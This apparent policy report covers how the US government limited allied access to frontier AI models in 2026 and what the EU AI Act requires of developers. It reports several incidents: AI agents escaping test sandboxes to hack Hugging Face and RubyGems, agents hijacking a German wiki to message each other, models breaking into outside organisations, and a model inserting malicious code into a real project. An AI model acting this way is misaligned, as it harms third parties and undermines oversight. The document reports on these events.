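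The halt doesn't cover everything. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). That month its partner Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests, published a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the best got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. On 24 November the centre published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a user beyond what they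 could manage without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are open until 22 February. Officials in Tokyo or Brussels can use the guidance and read the benchmark results, but they can't run the test themselves because Scale keeps its data private.

In June 2026, allies lost the US government's assessments of particular models, though they may have lost the most useful ones earlier. The CAISI evaluations that Budd and Axios name were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If those were typical, allies had already gone well over a year without published American tests of American models, and the June instruction mainly deprived them of reports on Chinese ones.

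### What might still pass in private

A more secretive CAISI could plausibly leave some allies better informed. It now has agreements with five large American developers, while AISI had two. In a classified setting, its testers can also ask questions that AISI's testers had to avoid on company servers. They can ask directly about a weapon or a weakness in a particular power grid, then compare the model's answer with classified government information. Security agencies would probably want these findings most, and no institute would publish them under any administration. Companies might also show more to a tester who doesn't publish.

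London and Washington already have a channel for such findings. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has shared secrets with the NSA for decades, and The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported in 2024 that the two governments had modelled their AI partnership on that relationship. American security agencies were also involved before the US institute became CAISI. On the day the network launched, the institute announced a taskforce on AI and national security that included the NSA and the Defense Department, and CAISI still convenes it.

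What is missing is any public example of a finding that travelled this way. The 2024 announcement of the company agreements named the British institute as a partner, and the one of May 2026 names no foreign partner at all. Under the June order, as Budd describes it, the director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but he doesn't mention allied governments. The order also led to a voluntary testing framework, which might settle the matter. The White House finalised it in August without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. (Whether Washington can limit what the companies themselves show to allies is a separate matter.)

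CAISI may also lack the staff to sustain much of an exchange with allies. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director left in the spring after four days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If Congress passes the bill, the centre might become a steadier partner. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a White House official who complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Associated Press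 reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

Intelligence channels would also reach fewer countries than published reports did. Of the other nine members of the network, only the UK, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, the group of English-speaking countries with which the US shares intelligence most freely. Japan, South Korea and France have narrower arrangements with Washington. The EU AI Office, a regulator, would struggle to use a classified assessment openly against a company even if it received one. The UK could check an American assessment against AISI's own results, much as the institutes did with the maths scores in 2024. Allies with fewer testers, or with none who see models before release, would mostly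 have to trust the American assessment.

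## Can Washington decide what American companies show foreign governments?

It can for a few weeks at a time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the order lasted 18 days. In September news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A newspaper reported 17 days later that the request had ended. Between June and September, officials restricted the launch of an OpenAI model and, according to anonymous sources, began to approve the lists of organisations that could use the strongest cyber models. Congress passed no new law for any of this, and apart from the June order, the companies were complying with requests they could in principle have refused.

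### A model for a chosen group

Access was already selective before the government stepped in. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it for general sale, and gave it only to a small, mainly American group through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the members as organisations that secure the world's most critical software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says they were companies and agencies that would use the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems and browsers.

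A government can learn from such a model in two ways. An agency that joins Glasswing can use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. A testing body can measure the model on its own tasks, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The think tank CEPA reported AISI's evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", a stronger claim than a test on a weakly defended network would support. However, AISI's first results may have understated the finished model's abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, noted that AISI had begun with a preliminary version and that the final preview, which it tested later,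 was a substantial step up.

Other governments mostly had to read AISI's findings. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, said in late April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to the model itself. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model. Anthropic made its offer at the end of that month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing, and that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend.

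It is unclear how much of the Commission's wait was Anthropic's choice. The White House had opposed wider access to Mythos Preview that spring. One reason given was a shortage of computing power, which Mowshowitz called an excuse because new test reports suggested that computing power had not been the constraint. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk", but the White House was now writing guidance to let agencies get round that designation and use the company's models. American officials therefore had some say over who got Mythos before they issued any formal order, though there is no public evidence that they turned down ENISA.

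### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing several agencies to set up voluntary tests that companies could join before releasing a frontier model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the scheme should be. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to compulsion.

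The order concerned two models Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed queries on some sensitive topics to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing, "in collaboration with the US government".

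At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Read literally, the order also covered AISI's staff. In the weeks before the launch, AISI and the US government had been among the bodies that helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards to find weaknesses.

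The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, draws on public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way round the safeguards. Researchers had supposedly found that it let users discover unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no details of the national security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations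 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order either.

#### What gave the department this power?

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown it rested on two grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
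- A provision of the export regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, among them China and Russia.

The second ground clearly does not fit an order that covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

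A more basic question is whether anything had been exported. People use Mythos 5 by sending text to Anthropic's servers and getting text back, and the model's parameters never leave the company. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought it did not yet have that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could have treated the model's answers as the export, since each answer plainly reaches a user. But the letter named the models, not their answers, and the bureau has previously said that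 potential access alone is not a release.

This technical point affects foreign testers directly. In 2023 British officials gave up asking for model weights and settled for testing through the developers' own servers. On the old reading of the rules, such testing involved no export, so the US government could not require a licence for it. On the reading behind the June letter, Commerce can require a licence every time a British official types a question into an American model.

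No court had settled the matter by the end of June. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the department who in the administration would decide on restoring access, whether other developers had received or would receive such orders, and whether a general control would go through public consultation and interagency review (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House hearing that the department's June letter had not had an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July.

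#### How it ended

The department relaxed the order in two steps, starting with American organisations. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for recipients on an attached list. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios wrote that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, and this first letter did little to help them.

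A second letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By July AISI was testing Mythos 5, which was one of the models involved in a safety incident at the institute that month. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) later published an analysis of why it did this.

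### Requests in place of orders

While the order was still in force, the government was also influencing what OpenAI could release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the company's safeguards.

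OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. On 26 June the company released the model to trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Agencies outside that group, American or foreign, had to wait for the wider release.

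What happened to the partner lists after that is less certain. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI, which runs an equivalent of Glasswing called Daybreak, now needed explicit government approval for the organisations on their lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report and links the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. One of CNBC's sources expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models.

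A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The denial is narrow, because a government can leave the release of a model to the company and still want a say in who is on the list. The Next Web concluded that the government now had de facto authority over the distribution of frontier AI. Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for such a broad claim, but Anthropic's later statements point the same way. When it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it made the model available only to a set of US organisations and said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include more domestic and international partners. Anthropic would have had little reason to describe the process that way if it felt free to choose its foreign partners.

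ENISA's experience is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the agency started testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after selected partners received it. The export order was in force for only 18 of the 93 days between the launch and the start of testing, so the other 75 must have some other cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* refers to months of talks, which could have been about Anthropic's terms, the EU's own procedures or permission from the US government. Anthropic launched the successor nine days before ENISA could start testing Mythos 5, and ENISA did not have access to the newer model.

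### Mythos 5.1 and the request about AISI

The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release, while giving access to similar American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had not evaluated an Anthropic model before release, and it led to fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that people familiar with the matter described concern in Whitehall and at AISI. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

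AISI lacked a version with the cyber filters relaxed, but it could still learn about the model in other ways. Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale on the same day. The technology site tbreak found that customers in the United Arab Emirates could use Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, and British testers could presumably buy access to Fable 5.1 too. They could also read the system card, in which Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Anthropic also raised its estimate there of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

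The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly connected the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The public could use these models from that day, so the request would have deprived AISI of its head start and perhaps of versions without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, remained unavailable to AISI after its launch.

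A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the White House could make the request "because they're American companies", and that it had treated every new frontier model this way.

#### Does the stated reason hold up?

Securing American systems first makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first people to have it can repair their systems before anyone else knows what to look for, and a government will usually want its own hospitals and power companies to be among them. But this argument applies to organisations that use the model on a large scale. AISI is a small group of testers who report weaknesses back to the developer, so giving it a model adds little to the number of people who could attack an American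 network. Doing so does add some risk, since the July incident showed that a model under test at AISI could reach real people and real software. Officials in Washington may well have had that incident in mind, but the official spoke about the security of American systems and did not mention AISI's.

The claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model is harder to accept. AISI and the US government worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks before its June launch. OpenAI gave AISI the more capable GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, in the same week that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time before the launch. If so, the policy only requires American testers to go first, and how much it restricts AISI depends on how long their tests take.

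Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House issued its instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on September 1 with the restriction already in place. Either the request reached Anthropic by launch day, or the company acted on an earlier understanding with the government, or it made the choice itself. The last explanation is less likely given Politico's account, in which Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. Anthropic declined to comment.

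#### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and would again let AISI have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, and took it as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Reuters had no immediate response from the president's representatives or from two of the companies, so the Telegraph was at first the only source for the reversal.

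Later evidence supports it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), list a section of the system card on tests by AISI. By 1 December AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. Both companies were therefore supplying the institute again within weeks. But AISI has so far published results on its hardest simulated network only for OpenAI's models, though it says it expects to test other developers' models there.

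It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 itself, as neither Butcher nor Reuters mentions a handover. Anthropic could have supplied it quietly in October, but its successor was only four weeks away by then, and both sides may have preferred to move on to the newer model.

### How long each government waited

The dates below come from the reports above. "Launch" means the day on which Anthropic first made the model available to its chosen partners.

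| Model | UK (AISI) | EU (ENISA) | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | No real wait; findings published six days after the announcement | Offer of access at the end of May | None had it for safety testing in April, apart from the US |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Tests of the shared model's safeguards before launch; order covering foreigners from 12 to 30 June; testing in July | 93 days, until 10 September | Order covering foreigners from 12 to 30 June |
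| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | At least 40 days, until the reversal reported on 11 October; no confirmed handover | Still without it when testing of Mythos 5 began | Excluded at launch, when only US organisations could have it |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | AISI tests appear in the system card | Organisations can apply | Organisations can apply |

The last column also applies to Japan and India, because a rule that admits only US organisations excludes the agencies of every other country. Anthropic has since formally widened access to its newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through the company's verification programmes. A foreign agency can therefore apply without waiting for an invitation, but it may be refused or have to wait for an answer.

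Delays like these are long compared with the time before a model is replaced. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, and AISI lacked access to it for at least 40 of those days. ENISA received Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had replaced it. A government in ENISA's position can still find flaws in its own systems, but what it learns about the frontier is one model out of date.

### A standing veto, or a run of improvised decisions?

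Those who see a lasting American veto in these events can point to their consistency. From the spring to September, American officials opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, cut off foreigners from its successor, limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners, reportedly took over the partner lists and put AISI behind American testers. Each time, American organisations got access first and foreign ones later, if at all. The companies went along every time, even without a legal order, and after June they knew that the Commerce Department could issue one at short notice. In its letter of 30 June, the department did not disown its legal theory and said only that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The official who spoke to Politico described the September request as settled policy.

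The individual decisions look much less settled. A tip from another company seems to have prompted the June order, which Commerce issued without interagency review ten days after the president chose a voluntary scheme. The order lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department, ONCD and the science office each intervened, and it is not obvious that anyone coordinated them. The president has argued that AI developers should largely police themselves, but Chatham House observed that his government was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had said it would not. Even people close to the administration objected. When China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." The September request seems to have been dropped because a British junior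 minister asked.

On balance, the evidence better supports the view that Washington improvised these decisions. There is no sign of a plan to keep allies ignorant of American models, and the two measures that affected them most both ended within weeks of becoming public. But as a result of these decisions, developers now expect to consult the government before they give a powerful cyber model to a foreign body, and officials have learned that a request is usually enough. This administration or a future one could use the same means more consistently.

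Washington could also turn the practice into a rule. In one approach Mayer Brown describes, BIS could define the technical features that make a model a concern and put such models in a holding category that already exists in the export regulations. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a licence. If the rule exempted allies' testers, allies might prefer it to the present arrangement, since an exemption in a published regulation is harder to withdraw than a favour. Without an exemption, AISI and everybody else would need American permission for each new model they test.

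Britain regained access quickly, but other countries may not. The UK had a minister who could lobby the White House and an institute, AISI, whose findings developers use to fix their safeguards. AISI had access to Mythos 5 again in July, when the EU, a far larger market, was still negotiating. A government with no testing institute has less to offer a developer and would probably find it harder to get a decision reversed.

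In both the British and European cases, the US government interfered with access that the companies gave voluntarily. AISI had no right to Mythos 5.1, and ENISA got Mythos 5 by invitation. The conflict would be more serious if foreign law required a company to share. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information from the same developers, and an American order as broad as June's could leave a company unable to obey both governments.

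## What do American providers have to tell the EU AI Office?

The EU requires by law much of what the UK gets from developers voluntarily. Under the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must notify the European Commission, keep documents ready for inspection and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to fine a company that doesn't answer its questions. According to a European Commission guide, the rules apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. OpenAI in San Francisco therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. The law is weakest before a model reaches the market, when the developer knows far more about it than anyone else. The summer's best-known AI incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them.

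### Notice of a large model

The strictest duties apply to a "model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters, which is where the six comes from.

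Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is 10% below the threshold of 10^25, so the developer does not have to notify the AI Office. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so its developer must notify the Office.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold, or from the day it becomes known that it will. The Commission could therefore hear of a model before its training is complete. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, as the Act's preamble notes (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), so they can work out the total in advance. The 200-billion-parameter model would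 cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through its training, but its developer would have known this when it planned the run.

However, the notice doesn't contain much. The provider has to include the information that shows the model meets the threshold (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*), and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It doesn't have to send test results. The threshold is also low by now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twice as many operations in 2023. The Commission learns from a notice that another large model is on its way, but not whether it will be much more capable than the last one.

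### Documents and incident reports

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, and the computing operations, time and energy used in training. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also describe how it evaluated the model and what it found. The leading American developers no longer publish several of these figures for some of their largest models. The AI Office can get them by requesting the documentation, which providers don't otherwise have to hand over.

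CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that Article 55 adds for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Of these, only the duty to report incidents requires providers to send the Office information without a request. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. A near miss inside a laboratory doesn't meet this definition, even if it reveals a lot about the model. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

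### Questions, tests and fines

Article 91 lets the Office request the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and anything else it needs to check whether a provider is complying. Requests have to be about compliance, so the Office couldn't easily ask a company when it expects its models to replace most programmers, for example, unless the answer bore on a duty in the Act. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office can also interview company staff during an investigation and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

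If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this access can extend to source code, and ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. AISI has no comparable right. The Act doesn't mention versions of a model without safeguards, though, and a provider might dispute whether it has to make one.

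After an investigation, the Office can ask a provider under Article 93 to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Office can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving wrong or misleading answers, or refusing access to a model.

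### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like or when the Office should see it. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 supplies much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET expects companies that follow the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways.

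A signatory first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will assess risks and at what level it will consider them unacceptable. It must give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. Under the Code, the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a company can comply with a fairly vague answer.

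For each model, the signatory then writes a Model Report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report documents how the company identified, analysed and reduced the model's risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators found. Going beyond a typical system card, the company must also explain how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and report developments that could change the overall risk, such as new ways of improving capabilities or written reasoning that is harder for humans to read.

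ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, stresses that the Model Report is due before a model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. If OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the EU on its release date, 3 September 2026, and used the whole extension, the full report was due on 24 September, weeks after AISI had tested the model.

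The Code also allows a company to redact a Model Report where national security laws require it. This exception could become important after the US order of June 2026. If the US government ever restricted which cyber test results American companies may share abroad, a company could leave those results out of its Model Report without breaking the Code.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

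| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After first reporting an incident, the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

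Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. When it opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. This makes little difference to what the Office learns about dangerous capabilities, because the frameworks, Model Reports and incident deadlines are in the chapter xAI signed. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has not promised to send Model Reports, so the Office may have to request the same information piece by piece.

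### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

A few weeks before the Office's powers took effect, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models exploited weaknesses in those environments to reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's later disclosures, that more than 700 agents escaped the company's internal controls, and that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

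Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had broken into three outside organisations. According to a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them live internet access. They therefore didn't need to escape, and they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Faisal attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, told the organisations on 27 July, and went public at the end of the month.

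An official said in a news report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Office could not yet fine anyone, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. It is hard to tell whether the companies were complying with the law or trying to stay on good terms with a regulator about to gain new powers.

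Other incidents reached the Office late or not at all. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report the Act required. That spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the company eventually sent a report, but a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when. He added that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

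### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Some press accounts wrongly give the date as 29 August, but Euractiv was already reporting the requests on 26 August. Before the requests, Mätzler writes, the Office's supervision had been very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

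Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about two sets of questions the AI Office had sent. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The second went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. These companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen didn't name any of them. She said the Office had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months, so a company that received no questions may have been telling the Office more than one that did.

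The questions about evaluators' access could also help governments outside the EU. A company that has to explain to a regulator how it treats external testers will find it harder to give them only three days of access through a chat window.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

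It isn't clear when these requests went out. Faisal dates them to 14 October, but in a speech that day Virkkunen mentioned requests the Office had already sent, without naming a company. The topics she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) are the same as in August. Some of what the press reported as a new step may therefore have been part of the August round.

In November the Office sent both companies follow-up questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a general trend in the technology, which suggests that the Office can use its compliance powers to learn about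 frontier AI as well as about past incidents.

By early December, the companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only the requests and the replies.

### What the Office holds, and who else can see it

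The Office is known to have OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the German wiki, Anthropic's account of its three break-ins, the documents both companies volunteered, and their answers to the requests. If the signatories have kept their promises, it should also have their safety frameworks and a Model Report for every model with systemic risk they have released since signing. There is no public list of these reports, so outsiders can't check whether they arrived on time or how detailed they are.

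Almost all of this material stays secret. Article 78 obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information it obtains under the Act. Companies would probably volunteer less without this protection, and a detailed report on a cyber weakness could help attackers. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

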